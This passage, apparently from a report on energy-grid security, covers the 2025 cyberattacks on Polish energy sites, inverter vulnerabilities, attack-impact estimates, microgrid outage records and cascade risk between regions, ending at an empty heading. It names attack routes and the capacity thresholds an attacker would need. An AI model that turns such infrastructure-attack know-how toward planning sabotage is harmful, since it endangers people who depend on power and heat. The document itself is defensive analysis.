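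ESET found no code in the wiper that targeted industrial equipment. If the wiper had worked, the plant would have lost data and computers but might have kept producing heat. The attackers also used a different wiper against a manufacturing company. CERT Polska believes a language model wrote much of that second wiper, and found that its method of corrupting files, which was meant to be faster than overwriting them completely, was slower.

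Officials disagreed about how close Poland came to a serious outage. A senior minister said the attacks came "very close" to causing a blackout for almost 500,000 people, while the Polish government's *Poland Stops Cyberattacks on Energy Infrastructure* (2026) quotes the prime minister as saying that the transmission network was never threatened. CERT Polska's findings support the prime minister's account. The large plant supplies heat to close to 500,000 customers, so the minister's figure probably fits a threat to heating better than a threat to electricity.

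CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, published in August 2026, describes an attack that stopped another, smaller cogeneration plant that morning. The plant heats the homes of about 50,000 people. The attackers shut down its steam turbine and the system that treats its process water. Staff reset the controllers and reloaded their programs from backups. They began the recovery while the intruders were still in the network, and the plant was running again before any customer lost heat or electricity.

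Contractors were doing maintenance at the time, and the plant at first blamed them for the shutdown. It reported the incident only for information, but CERT Polska investigated because it knew about the other attacks. Recognizing an attack on scattered sites generally requires comparing reports from many of them, because the staff at each site may see what looks like an ordinary local fault.

The investigation took more than three months. CERT Polska found that the attackers had used one of the wind farms to enter a private mobile data network. The local distribution company used this network to communicate with generators, and the cogeneration plant was also on it. The network's settings let any connected device contact any other, and the plant's device still had a factory password. The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months* notes that the wind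 farm and the plant had no direct relationship apart from this network. CERT Polska believes this was the first real attack to use such a route.

The grid could easily have done without the wind farm, but the attackers used it to reach a plant that tens of thousands of people needed in freezing weather. Adding up the megawatts at the 30 farms would not have revealed that danger. The same network setting was common in Poland and is widely used in other countries, according to CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026).

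### Which Russian service was responsible

Within weeks, Polish officials blamed groups linked to Russia's intelligence services, but investigators disagreed about which service was responsible. ESET attributed the wiper, with medium confidence, to Sandworm, the military intelligence group that it also blames for the Ukrainian blackouts of 2015 and 2016. The wiper resembled one that Sandworm had used in Ukraine, and the attackers tried to spread it by one of the group's usual methods. With moderate confidence, Dragos blamed Electrum, a group that overlaps with Sandworm.

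CERT Polska found the similarities in the software too general to settle the question. It also found that the hacked servers and routers the attackers had worked through largely matched those of a different group, known as Static Tundra or Berserk Bear. In July 2026 the British government and EU member states formally blamed Centre 16 of Russia's Federal Security Service (FSB), according to the UK government's *UK and EU strike Russian cyber networks with new sanctions*. The European Union's *Cyber / Russia* statement also says that Centre 16 sabotaged Polish cogeneration plants. Neither statement gives technical evidence. The Record's *Russia's FSB blamed for Poland grid attack* reports that Russia denies carrying out such operations.

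Both explanations could be partly right. ESET attributed only the wiper to Sandworm and allowed that another group might have broken in first, as it had seen in Ukraine in 2025. But CERT Polska's evidence covers more of the operation, from the first break-in to the wiper, so the case for the FSB is stronger. The FSB group was publicly known mainly for breaking into networks, with a strong interest in energy companies, and CERT Polska knows of no earlier destructive attack publicly attributed to it. A power company that finds a quiet intruder in its network therefore cannot assume it only wants information.

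### Weaknesses in solar inverters

The attack in Poland targeted commercial farms. Several research teams have examined whether attackers could do the same to the far more numerous small solar systems on homes and businesses.

In 2025 the cybersecurity company Forescout reported 46 new flaws in products from SMA, Sungrow and Growatt, three of the world's ten largest inverter makers. SecurityWeek reported that SMA and Sungrow had fixed all of their flaws, while most of Growatt's were still unfixed in late February 2025. Fixes also have to be installed on inverters already in use, and Hui and colleagues point out that inverters stay in use for a long time and that many owners pay no attention to their security. They also cite a Dutch government inspection in which none of nine inverters met cybersecurity requirements.

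Raymaker and colleagues searched internet scans for solar equipment that anyone online could contact. They found 66,379 devices in more than 150 countries, and at least 11,826 of them appeared to run software with known flaws. The team inferred the flaws mainly from version numbers and did not break into the devices, so some may not be vulnerable in practice. Manufacturers can reduce the exposure. Enphase told the researchers that it had worked to do so between two scans about four months apart. Over that period, the number of exposed Enphase devices fell from 451 to 394, while the number from Growatt rose from 939 to 1,128.

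Directly exposed devices are probably a smaller danger to a large grid than the manufacturers' online services. The researchers identified 571 exposed and vulnerable devices on Oahu, Hawaii, with a total capacity of 41.1 megawatts, an average of about 72 kilowatts. If that average held for all 11,826 devices, their total capacity would be about 0.85 gigawatts, spread over many separate grids. By contrast, more than a dozen manufacturers each control well over 3 gigawatts of solar capacity in Europe, according to Euronews (2025).

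### How much has to fail at once

*Solutions for PV Cyber Risks to Grid Stability* (Davidson, Müller-Mienack and colleagues, 2025), a study by the consultancy DNV for the solar industry's trade body, SolarPower Europe, concludes that an attacker who took over 3 gigawatts of generating capacity could seriously affect Europe's power grid. That capacity equals 600,000 household solar systems of 5 kilowatts each. A serious effect would not necessarily be a blackout. The output lost would depend on the sunshine, and at night it would be zero.

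Goerke and colleagues estimated what share of Europe's small devices an attacker would need in order to exceed the grid's 4.5 gigawatts of fast reserve. Hui and colleagues, who summarize this estimate, object that it treated the reserve as fixed and left out the grid's inertia. Such estimates may therefore exaggerate the effect of an attack.

Their own study, which uses a year of market data from an unnamed Australian state, concludes that suddenly losing about 0.2 gigawatts of rooftop solar at a bad moment could trigger automatic load shedding within seconds. Total demand at such moments was between 2.4 and 3.2 gigawatts. The result follows partly from the simulation's design, since the team made each loss 10 percent larger than the available reserve. The more informative finding is how small that reserve sometimes was compared with the solar power on the grid.

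The team cautions that the inertia of customers' own machines is hard to estimate and that defenders might detect an attacker coordinating many inverters. Defenders could also disconnect the devices after one attack, which would make a repeat harder. Even if load shedding began, the grid might survive.

Raymaker and colleagues calculated the worst an attacker could do on Oahu with the 41.1 megawatts, which is less than 4 percent of the island's peak demand of 1,100 megawatts. Voltage could fall below 80 percent of normal at 18 of the model's 37 junctions; the acceptable minimum is 90 percent. The attacker could also overload 6 of the 89 lines by up to 12 percent. Such a small share matters because inverters can affect local voltage as well as the supply of power.

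These results are upper limits for a realistic synthetic model of Oahu's network. The team assumed that the attacker controlled every device at once. It calculated the worst case separately for each junction and line, so the worst cases could not all happen together. A real attacker would probably achieve less, because grid operators would respond and the attacker would know less about the grid.

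No cyberattack on small generators is publicly known to have caused a blackout. The closest real example of the physical effect is South Australia's accidental blackout in 2016. A storm had damaged the grid, and a setting shared by turbines at scattered wind farms helped cause the collapse.

### Choosing defenses

Using different passwords at every site is the cheapest improvement, and the Polish attack is direct evidence for it. Using different makes of equipment is harder because ten manufacturers dominate the market. A mixed fleet also costs more to maintain and can be slower to repair. Owners who do mix equipment need to check whether different brands sell the same product or rely on the same online service.

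Separating sites on the communication network would also have helped in Poland. CERT Polska recommends blocking direct contact between devices on private mobile networks unless they need it, and trusting those networks no more than the internet. A wind farm could still report to the distribution company, but an intruder at the wind farm would have a harder time reaching a heating plant.

The Polish farms kept generating because their local controls worked offline. An attack on communications does little harm if a wind turbine or inverter can keep running on its own settings, but it causes a loss of power if the equipment shuts down whenever it loses contact with its manufacturer. The drawback of offline operation is that the grid operator cannot reduce the output of an unreachable solar farm when there is too much power. A generator may also keep running on settings that an intruder has already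 changed, though safe limits that nobody can change remotely would reduce this risk.

Signed updates let a device reject software that did not come from its manufacturer, but only if the signature check is turned on. Nobody had turned it on for the Polish controllers, and even if it had been on, the attackers might have bypassed it through a flaw that the manufacturer later fixed. Signatures also do not stop an intruder who logs in with a stolen password and uses ordinary commands, or a harmful update that the manufacturer itself has signed.

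Limits on remote commands address that gap. *SolarPower Europe calls for stronger cybersecurity measures* (pv magazine, 2024) describes the trade body's proposal for a security layer to monitor commands that manufacturers and other companies send to many small devices. The layer could also limit how fast a fleet's output changes. With a limit of 20 megawatts a minute, an intruder would need 25 minutes to switch off 500 megawatts, which might give operators time to start other plants and cut the connection. The limit would have to work independently of the manufacturer's service, or an intruder there could remove it. Grid operators sometimes need to reduce solar output quickly in an emergency, and any exception for them would need its own strong protection.

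SolarPower Europe's *Solutions for PV Cyber Risks to Grid Stability* also recommends that companies control fleets of small devices only from places with security equivalent to the EU's. China already bars anyone abroad from controlling devices in its networks, according to PV Tech. Such a rule could make it harder for a foreign government to pressure a manufacturer into switching off inverters. It would do less to stop hackers, who can work through compromised computers inside the country. Some of the intruders' connections to the large Polish cogeneration plant came from Polish internet addresses.

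Defenders can reduce the danger by securing only some of the devices. In the Oahu model, the low voltages disappear if an attacker can reach less than 40 percent of the exposed capacity, or about 16 megawatts. Some lines could still overload, and four are at risk at 30 percent. To prepare for attacks that succeed, Hui and colleagues propose matching reserves to the amount of solar power being generated, so that the grid has more backup when an attack could cut off more power. Those reserves have to come from equipment that the same attack cannot disable. If they consist of batteries that use the same online service as the solar panels, an intruder may be able to switch off both.

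## Microgrid programs and how they performed in real outages

A microgrid can run without the main grid, which makes it attractive as protection against an attack on the grid or its communications. Programs usually report how many megawatts or sites they have installed. Information about which users kept power during outages, for how long and at what cost is more important but much scarcer. Some of the clearest evidence comes from single buildings and university campuses rather than the large programs.

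### American bases cut off on purpose

US law requires military bases, by the end of fiscal year 2030, to have energy available for their critical missions at least 99.9 percent of the time each year, which allows just under nine hours without power. To comply, a base that lost its outside supply for two weeks would have to power those missions itself for almost all of that time. But where the local grid is reliable, a base could meet the requirement for years without any working backup, so compliance is weak evidence that it could survive a long blackout.

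The Army's 2022 climate strategy set a target of a microgrid on every installation by 2035. The Pentagon has since cut back its climate programs, so the target may no longer be in force.

The law also requires each military department to hold at least five "Black Start" exercises a year through fiscal year 2032, according to the U.S. Army's *USACE Black Start Exercise Brings Light to Readiness*. These exercises are more informative than targets because staff disconnect a base from commercial power and see whether its critical missions can continue on backup generators. (Engineers use "black start" to mean restarting a dead regional grid, which these exercises do not involve.) The results matter particularly to the Army because a brigade usually has to stay where it is during an outage, while an air wing may be able to fly from somewhere else.

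Fort Stewart in Georgia lost power at 8:30 a.m. on April 8, 2026, in a test of whether it could operate without power for eight hours. Generators were running across the base within a minute, but a crew had to work on one to get it back online (U.S. Army, *Fort Stewart-Hunter Army Airfield goes dark for Black Start*, 2026). An earlier drill there had revealed gaps in equipment and staff responses (*Installation exercise paves road to “Black Start”*, from DVIDS, the US military's media service). At Fort Carson in Colorado, the exercise revealed discrepancies in grid components and power storage systems, some of them new (U.S. Army, *Black Start tests Fort Carson resiliency*).

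The best argument for the exercises is that they reveal such faults on a planned date, so the base can repair them before an attack. A generator that has passed its monthly check may still fail when it has to power a real building.

But the exercises are easier than a real blackout. Fort Hood in Texas planned to cut power to nearly the whole post for 8 to 12 hours in March 2022, but exempted its hospital and airfield, according to Fort Cavazos Media Center's *Fort Hood (Now designated Fort Cavazos) to conduct post-wide power outage exercise* (2022). Camp Humphreys in South Korea cut power only to selected buildings, and some staff had to move elsewhere to keep working (DVIDS's *No power, no problem*). At Fort McCoy in Wisconsin, staff in buildings with working generators carried on as usual, while many others worked remotely (DVIDS's *Fort McCoy holds Black Start exercise test energy resiliency*).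 They could work remotely because the surrounding towns still had electricity and internet service, which many of them would have lost in a regional blackout.

An eight-hour test is also too short to check fuel deliveries. A base can pass with one full tank per generator, even if the depot that refills the tanks has no power for its pumps.

A successful blackout exercise is not necessarily a test of a microgrid. At Fort Buchanan in Puerto Rico, the health clinic, the commissary (the base's grocery store) and the welcome center stayed open through a simulated eight-hour blackout in May 2025. *Why the World's Leading Organizations Run Black Start Exercises*, published by EIS Council, which promotes such exercises, credits reliable generators and good coordination. When each building has its own separate generator, a building whose generator fails cannot draw power from the others. A microgrid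 can share the remaining power, but its switches and controls can also fail, and a test of separate generators does not check them.

### Two campuses that ran alone

American universities have more experience of running as islands during real outages, because many own cogeneration plants that operate every day. When Hurricane Sandy blacked out much of the New York area in 2012, Princeton's campus went dark for 20 minutes, then ran its lights and heating on its own gas turbine, according to National Geographic. The university needed outside power to return long enough to restart the turbine. Without it, a working plant with plenty of gas might have stayed off for much longer. A small generator that can start the turbine without outside power removes that weakness.

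Montclair State University's microgrid in New Jersey islanded by mistake on a cold day in early 2019, about a month after it started up. The telephone lines that carried data on the condition of the utility's grid had failed. Without confirmation that the utility had power, the controls disconnected the campus, and the microgrid supplied all of it for nine hours. In Microgrid Knowledge's *When Your Campus Microgrid Works So Well No One Notices*, the university's vice president for facilities said that nobody knew until a phone alert arrived.

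This is strong evidence that the microgrid could power a full campus in winter. It also shows that a communications failure alone can split off part of a grid. The split did no harm in New Jersey, but an attacker who cut the same kind of link at many microgrids could disconnect them all from the main grid at once, cutting off any surplus power they had been supplying.

Montclair State was also well prepared for a longer outage. Its 5.4-megawatt gas turbine is backed up by 5.3 megawatts of emergency generation, which can run on natural gas or, if the gas supply fails, on stored fuel oil for more than four days (Montclair State University's *An Island Forms in New Jersey*).

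### Puerto Rico's home batteries

Hurricane Maria destroyed transmission lines across Puerto Rico in 2017 and cut power to 1.6 million customers. Full restoration took nearly a year. Public money then helped many households buy solar panels and batteries. The IEA reports that many of these homes kept their power when Hurricane Fiona struck in 2022 and the central system failed.

Fiona tested the systems in a real outage, and the homes that stayed on did not depend on repair crews. However, the agency did not report how many homes failed or how long the others lasted. Fiona's winds were also much weaker than Maria's. Another storm like Maria might tear off panels that survived in 2022, leaving the house with only the charge left in its battery.

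By 2025 Puerto Rico had about 185,000 home batteries, and a program had pooled more than 81,000 of them into a virtual power plant, a fleet of small devices that a company controls as if they were one power station. When the grid is short of power, the program draws on the batteries for two to four hours, usually in the evening. Owners get a day's notice and are paid $1.25 per kilowatt-hour. Since the summer of 2025 the program has enrolled every battery owner automatically, but owners can opt out or set a level below which their battery will not discharge.

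The pool provides 20 to 30 megawatts, about 1 percent of Puerto Rico's peak demand of around 3,000 megawatts. That is enough to avoid some load shedding on a difficult evening but far too little to power the territory.

The batteries in a pool of this kind feed power into lines that are already live, in step with the main grid, which delivers it to whoever needs it. When the grid fails, a switch must disconnect each house, and its battery then supplies that house alone, so the 81,000 batteries form up to 81,000 separate islands rather than a single large one. They cannot send power to a clinic down the street unless the neighborhood has a microgrid with its own switches and controls.

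The IEA calls the pooled batteries a "national resilience backbone" and cites Hurricane Fiona as evidence. The homes that kept power during the storm did so by disconnecting from the grid, before the pool reached its present form. Their success is a reason to buy batteries, but it does not show that a pool would survive a hurricane or an attack.

Supporting the grid can also leave homes with less backup power. When the 81,000 batteries together supply 30 megawatts, each provides an average of 370 watts, or about 1.5 kilowatt-hours over four hours. A typical home battery holds around 13 kilowatt-hours, enough to run a refrigerator and a few lights at 300 watts for 43 hours without sun. Helping the grid for an evening would shorten that by about five hours. Operators can leave the batteries full before a hurricane because they have a forecast. An attack may come without warning, so the reserve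 level each owner chooses matters more.

### Vinnytsia and Khmelnytskyi

The IEA says the five microgrids in Ukraine's Vinnytsia region are "capable of" supplying neighboring settlements in a complete blackout, apparently based on the local utility's own notice about preparing for the winter of 2023–24. Mother Jones' *Putin Tried to Freeze Ukraine. Instead, He Sparked an Energy Revolution* describes what may be the same five microgrids, but places them in the city of Vinnytsia and lists a wider mix of solar, gas and hydropower with storage. Neither account mentions a blackout in which the microgrids supplied power, so their capability is best treated as a design claim.

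Ukraine's microgrids may have had little opportunity to be tested. The head of the country's grid operator said in late 2025 that the whole system had not suffered an uncontrolled collapse since 2022, according to Semafor's *Ukraine's grid confronts the possibility of total collapse*. The power cuts since then had been deliberate rationing. But local blackouts were common. UNN's *Vinnytsia region suffered a massive attack from Russia, critical infrastructure was hit* (2026) reported that a Russian attack cut off 50 settlements in the region in early February 2026. It is unclear whether any of the microgrids was near enough to help.

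The main boiler houses in the city of Vinnytsia have over 5 megawatts of cogeneration. The mayor told 112.ua that this was enough to keep heat and hot water running in more than half of the city's high-rise buildings during outages. The mayor also said the city was still working on a single energy island for its most important critical loads.

The Khmelnytskyi university system is often presented as a 4,400-kilowatt microgrid. Mother Jones lists a gas cogeneration unit, 264 kilowatts of solar panels, a diesel plant and a gas boiler house. The boiler house, which produces only heat, has a capacity of 3,900 kilowatts, according to *Use of Energy-Saving Technologies in Higher Education Institutions* (Matiukh, Skyba and colleagues, 2022). The 4,400-kilowatt total probably includes the boiler house, which would mean the university can generate only a few hundred kilowatts of electricity.

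Matiukh and colleagues, who work at the university, describe a project to save money. The boiler house let several buildings leave the city's heating network, and it lowers the heat at night and on weekends. It cost 1.36 million hryvnias and saved about 800,000 a year, so it paid for itself in 1.7 years. They measured those savings but did not report the system running as an electrical island, and Mother Jones gives no outage record for it either.

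Khmelnytskyi's municipal heating utility, which is separate from the university, has 15 cogeneration plants that supplied its facilities with electricity for almost the whole winter of 2023–24. In 2023 the plants generated 21 million kilowatt-hours, an average of about 2.4 megawatts, and the utility used 15 million kilowatt-hours and sold the rest, according to Панкратова (2024), in *The authorities built their own network of small generation in Khmelnytskyi*. The plants clearly work, but they could sell power only while connected to the grid, so the total does not measure how well they run without it.

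Better evidence of islanding comes from Mykolaiv, a port city near the front. The head of the regional administration said the city had activated its "energy island" twice, when shelling threatened to cut off heating citywide. The island could supply 65 percent of the city's critical infrastructure, with a goal of 91 percent, according to NikVesti's *«The Energy Island» can provide 65% of the power needed*. This is an official's account of an official program, without durations or a list of what stayed on. In 2024, the mayor planned for at least a few hours of supply.

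On a much smaller scale, a children's rehabilitation center in Mykolaiv kept operating through 32 hours of shelling in December 2025, Mother Jones reports. The center has 26 solar panels and 100 kilowatt-hours of batteries. It treats 70 patients a day and lets in residents who have no heat at home. The power cut may have been shorter than the shelling, but if the grid was down for all 32 hours, full batteries could have supplied about 3 kilowatts on average, plus the panels' December output.

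Ukrainian planners' list of successes is not much longer. *Аналіз впровадження мікромереж в Україні* (2025), a review of the country's microgrids by RST при Міненерго, a support team at the energy ministry, gives three examples and does not include Vinnytsia or Khmelnytskyi. One is a solar and battery system in the town of Dolyna that supplies more than 100 households. Another, in Ternopil, is still a concept. The local distribution company has issued connection terms for 44 megawatts of gas-fired cogeneration, but the city also needs new automation, software and switching equipment before it can run independently of the main grid.

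Much of that work is wiring. Jermalavičius and colleagues describe Ukrainian projects to give critical loads separate lines, so that a small generator can serve a hospital without also supplying the homes around it.

### What a protected kilowatt costs

Cost per kilowatt of critical load is a more useful measure of a microgrid than cost per kilowatt installed. If a 5-megawatt microgrid protects 1 megawatt of critical load and 4 megawatts of offices, each kilowatt of critical load costs five times the installed price per kilowatt to protect, unless the offices are worth protecting too.

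The total hours of outages each year matter even more. Suppose a microgrid for a steady 1 megawatt of critical load costs $4 million and lasts 20 years. Leaving out interest, fuel and maintenance, that is $200,000 a year, or $200 per kilowatt. With nine hours of outages a year, it costs about $22 for each kilowatt-hour supplied during an outage. Ukrainian households went without power for 1,951 hours in 2025, according to the IEA. With that many outage hours every year, the same microgrid would cost about 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.

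A diesel generator at a fifth of the price would cost about $4.40 per kilowatt-hour if it ran nine hours a year, plus fuel, and would be the better purchase if outages were always short. In outages as long as Ukraine's, fuel becomes the main expense. A generator that burns a quarter of a liter per kilowatt-hour, at $1.50 a liter, uses about 38 cents of diesel per kilowatt-hour, so a more expensive system that burns less could be worth buying.

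These averages obscure the risk of a coordinated attack, the event planners fear most. The IEA describes a method that multiplies the losses an investment would avoid by the probability of the event. Nobody knows that probability well for a coordinated attack, so the result depends heavily on a guess.

Savings on ordinary days can make the decision to build a microgrid depend less on a guess about future outages. Montclair State says that its cogeneration plant and microgrid save it more than $4 million a year. Most of that probably comes from producing heat and power together, which would save money even if the campus could never island. A university that already wants such a plant pays extra only for the switches, controls and backup generators needed for protection. For a water utility with no use for the heat, much more of the system's cost has to be justified by protection alone.

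Puerto Rico's program pays $1.25 per kilowatt-hour, but for a different service. At that rate, 30 megawatts for four hours costs the program $150,000. The owners and public subsidies have already paid for the batteries.

### Who pays and who is left out

Taxpayers fund the American bases, but people outside the fence generally get no power from them. In Puerto Rico, federal and local programs helped households, including some with low incomes, buy equipment. Even so, if each of the 185,000 batteries belongs to a different customer, only about one in nine customers has one.

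European governments pay for most of Ukraine's new local energy systems, including all the solar installations in Mykolaiv that Mother Jones describes. Cities also contribute. Vinnytsia repays businesses up to 1 million hryvnias for renewable generation and up to 2 million if they add batteries with at least half the power rating of the generators, according to recovery.win's *У Вінниці розвивають енергетичні острови*. The city first offered this only to small and medium-sized firms but later included large ones.

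Apartment residents can get public funding for energy projects if their building has an owners' association. EUIdeas reports that Kyiv shares the cost of rooftop solar with these associations, and that national grants can cover up to 70 percent of the cost of a building's energy improvements. But when the full-scale war began, only about 38,000 of Ukraine's 181,000 apartment buildings had an association. Jermalavičius and colleagues note that the rest had no legal body to apply for the money or look after the equipment. Small firms, municipal utilities and even some regional grid companies lacked the skills to plan and run such projects.

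Areas near a power plant can also lose power. The Mykolaiv region generates about ten times the electricity it uses, but its residents still have scheduled power cuts. In Pivdennoukrainsk, a town in the region with no alternative source of energy, residents asked for shorter cuts. Officials replied that special treatment would discriminate against other consumers, NikVesti reports.

### Whether private backup weakens the shared grid

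That reply depends on people accepting that they are all in the same system. One objection to private microgrids is that they let the richest and most influential customers opt out of it. A factory owner whose lights stay on has less reason to press for a new substation or to vote for the taxes that pay for one.

Customers who generate their own power can also raise other customers' bills. Suppose a grid company has fixed costs of $100 million a year and sells 1 billion kilowatt-hours, so it must charge 10 cents per kilowatt-hour to cover those costs. If self-generation cuts its sales by a fifth, the charge rises to 12.5 cents. People who cannot afford a battery pay most of the increase, and more of those who can afford one have a reason to leave the grid.

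Some of this pressure is visible in Ukraine. Andriy Martynyuk of Ecoclub, a group that helps communities build renewables, told Mother Jones that individual consumers want to get off the grid however they can, and called the process a bit chaotic. Olena Pavlenko, who heads DiXi Group, told the Kyiv Independent that rushed decentralization might cause problems in a few years, but that the country had no choice. Large companies can also avoid some power cuts, because since August 2024 Ukraine has exempted a business from the outage schedules if it imports at least 80 percent of its electricity.

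Private backup can free power for others during a shortage. When a hospital or factory supplies itself, the grid operator has more left for homes. Electricity imports arranged by a factory can add to the national supply, at least while the cross-border lines have spare capacity. Private equipment can also feed the grid directly, as Puerto Rico's batteries and Khmelnytskyi's cogeneration plants do.

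This reply works better for a shortage of generation than for a wrecked substation, which may leave no route for a factory's spare power to reach the homes that need it. It also doesn't solve the billing problem. A grid company can reduce that problem by charging for the connection itself instead of recovering all its costs through the price of each kilowatt-hour, so that customers who keep the grid as a backup continue to pay for it. But a fixed charge takes a larger share of a poor household's income, so those households would need a discount, and a high enough charge would give owners of large systems a reason to disconnect completely.

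## Whether links between regions spread failure or bring help

A region's links to its neighbors can spread a failure into the region, but they can also bring in power during a shortage. In Ukraine, the same lines have done both within an hour. A region that disconnects from the shared grid therefore faces the same trade-off as a factory owner who does so.

### How one lost line becomes a blackout

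Suppose a region imports 900 megawatts over three identical lines. Each carries 300 megawatts and can safely carry 400. If one line fails, the other two carry 450 each, and over the next few minutes they heat up and sag. When one of them touches a tree or trips, the last line has to carry all 900 megawatts and trips almost at once. The region is now an island with a shortage of 900 megawatts, and it will collapse unless load shedding works within seconds.

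Before the second line failed, operators could have stopped the cascade by disconnecting 100 megawatts of demand, which would have brought the two remaining lines back to 400 megawatts each. They would have had to notice the overload and act in time. An attack that prevents operators from seeing the state of the grid can therefore make a cascade more likely even if it opens no breakers.

If a region imports power over three 400-megawatt lines, it should import no more than 800 megawatts under the N-1 criterion, so that any one line can fail safely. To withstand suddenly losing two lines, it would have to keep imports below 400 megawatts, a third of the lines' total capacity. Protecting a grid against a coordinated attack in this way leaves most of the capacity of its links unused on ordinary days.

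### How the same lines bring help

When one generator in a synchronized grid fails, all the others respond. In an isolated region whose running generators are rated at 5,000 MVA, with an inertia constant of 4 seconds, losing a plant that supplies 500 megawatts makes the frequency start to fall at about 0.6 hertz per second. If the region belongs to a 300,000-MVA grid with the same inertia constant, the frequency starts to fall at about 0.01 hertz per second, which gives slower equipment time to respond.

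The neighbors have 98 percent of the generating capacity in that large grid, so they automatically supply about 490 of the missing 500 megawatts over the links. If the lines have enough spare capacity, customers notice nothing, but if the lines are already nearly full, the extra power overloads them. South Australia lost its link to Victoria in 2016 after extra power flowed in to replace lost output from its wind farms.

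### A model in which some links help and too many hurt

These two effects suggest that there may be a best number of links. *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks* (Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht, 2011) looks for it with a sandpile model, which represents stress on the grid as grains of sand. The grains fall at random on the nodes of a network, and each node's number of links determines how much sand it can hold. When a node has too much, it topples and passes one grain to each neighbor, which may then topple too. A small share of the grains disappears as they move, so the network never fills up.

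The team simulated two networks of 2,000 nodes each, in which every node had three links inside its own network. It then varied the share of nodes that also had a link to the other network, and counted the cascades that toppled more than half of a network. Such cascades became about 70 percent less likely as the share rose from 0.1 percent (roughly 2 links between the networks) to about 7.5 percent (roughly 150 links), but became more likely again as the share rose further.

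A few links reduce the risk of large cascades because the neighboring network usually absorbs the extra load. With many links, large cascades spread from the neighbor more easily. Each new link also lets the nodes it connects hold more sand (the model's load), which can feed a larger cascade.

The best number of links depends on whose losses count. As the team added links, the largest cascades across both networks grew, even while each network individually became safer. Most of that growth came from the extra load that came with the new links. When the team instead replaced links within each network with links between them, the largest combined cascades did not grow significantly. Small cascades also became more common with more links. If one network had a lower capacity than the other, its best number of links was lower than the other's.

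Brummitt and colleagues also ran the model on the layouts of two real grids in the southeastern United States, with 439 and 504 nodes and eight links between them. They compared zero, eight and 16 links, and found that more links reduced the largest cascades in an individual grid. They had no principled way to add many more links, so they found the point at which extra links start to harm a single grid only in the random networks.

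### What simple network models leave out

Brummitt and colleagues acknowledge that their sandpile model ignores Ohm's and Kirchhoff's laws, which determine how current divides among the paths of a circuit, and that its load does not flow from generators to users. In its defense, they say that it closely resembles some engineers' models of blackouts, and that real blackouts show a similar pattern of many small events and a few enormous ones.

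Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack (2010), in *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?*, tested a simpler kind of model. They assessed how power networks respond to random failures and directed attacks, using two measures based only on the map of connections and a third based on blackout size. They concluded that judging a grid's vulnerability from the map alone can be misleading. This criticism applies only partly to the sandpile model, which does move load from node to node, though not along the paths electricity would take.

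Adding a line between two regions can reduce the power they can safely exchange, because of how power divides between the lines. Suppose a single line can carry 400 megawatts, and a utility adds a second with half the impedance and a limit of 100 megawatts. The new line carries twice as much power as the old one, so it reaches its limit when the total is 150 megawatts. Adding it has therefore cut the safe transfer from 400 megawatts to 150. Operators can avoid this by leaving the new line open or installing equipment to control its flow. In the sandpile model, by contrast, an added link always adds capacity.

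Newer studies that calculate physical flows can identify such weak points. For example, Raymaker and colleagues calculated which of Oahu's lines an attacker could overload. Such calculations need detailed grid data, which is one reason researchers still use simpler models.

The sandpile model also has no operators, no automatic load shedding and no attacker. Its grains land at random, while an attacker can choose the line whose loss does the most damage. The 7.5 percent figure is therefore no guide to how many lines a country should build. The more general argument, that neighbors can both absorb trouble and pass it on, fits what has happened on real grids.

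### Europe splits into three

On November 4, 2006, operators switched off a 380,000-volt line in northern Germany. Other lines overloaded and tripped in a cascade, splitting the continental grid into western, northeastern and southeastern areas. In *Analysis of the blackout in Europe on November 4, 2006*, Li, Sun and Chen (2007) attribute the cascade partly to poor coordination between grid operators. In an interim report, UCTE (2006), then the association of the continent's grid operators, ranked the disturbance as the most severe in its history by the number of operators involved and the size of the frequency change.

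The western and southeastern areas were short of power, while the northeast had too much. According to Modern Power Systems, reserve generators and load shedding restored normal frequency fairly quickly in the two areas with shortages. More than 15 million customers lost power for about two hours (Surf Wiki's *2006 European blackout*). Operators rejoined the three areas within hours.

Separation helped contain the disturbance in that no area collapsed completely and each could correct its own frequency. But nobody had chosen the boundaries, and the split caused some of the harm. The west had been importing power across the break, so it had to disconnect customers when that supply stopped. Without any links, those customers would have been safe from a mistake in Germany, but the west would have needed its own plants to replace the imports.

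The size of the three areas also helped, because each covered several countries and had many generators that could respond. A much smaller island formed in the Czech Republic on July 4, 2025, and collapsed immediately. Supply inside it was so far below demand that load shedding could not stop the fall in frequency, according to ENTSO-E's *4 July 2025 grid incident in the Czech Republic* (2026). Twelve of the country's 400,000-volt lines were already out of service that day for upgrades, maintenance or repairs (ENTSO-E, 2025). Planners had checked that the grid met the N-1 criterion and had prepared remedies for three possible failures.

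Continental Europe's power grid also split on January 8, 2021, with no major effect on consumers. *Continental Europe electricity system separation incident of 8 January 2021* (2021), by the EU agency for cooperation between energy regulators (ACER), credits this to swift coordination between grid operators. A split can therefore cause anything from a brief disturbance to a blackout, depending largely on how much power was crossing the boundary and how quickly each side can replace it.

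### Ukraine's 20 days alone

Until 2022, most of Ukraine's grid was synchronized with those of Russia and Belarus, and only a small area in the southwest with the European grid. Ukraine had been preparing to move the rest since 2017, and the operators originally planned to connect it in 2023, according to Swissgrid's *Emergency synchronisation of the power systems in Ukraine and Moldova* (2022).

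As one step in the preparation, Ukrenergo tested whether Ukraine's grid could run alone. It disconnected from Russia and Belarus on February 24, 2022, for what it expected to be three days. Russia invaded a few hours later. Ukrenergo completed the test during the fighting, and Ukraine then decided not to reconnect, as iclub.energy's *Ukrainian power system is fully synchronised with the European power network ENTSO-E* recounts. Reconnecting would have made the grid's stability depend partly on operators in the country attacking Ukraine.

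On February 27, Ukrenergo asked the European operators for an emergency connection (CMS's *Ukrainian energy system joins unified European electricity system ENTSO-E*). Moldova asked the next day. The operators joined both countries to the continental grid on March 16, after Ukraine had run alone for 20 days. They could act so quickly because they had already carried out studies and taken measures to reduce the risks, according to ENTSO-E's *Continental Europe successful synchronisation with Ukraine and Moldova power systems* (2022). Ukraine had also invested more than 700 million euros in its grid and cybersecurity over six years.

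These 20 days are good evidence that a large country can run its grid alone under attack, though conditions were favorable. Ukraine still had surplus capacity, and Russia did not begin its mass strikes on the grid until October. Ukrenergo had also prepared to disconnect on that date, as the Baltic operators did three years later. Both Ukraine and the Baltic countries disconnected from the Russian-controlled grid to join another one, not to stay alone.

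### How much help Europe can send

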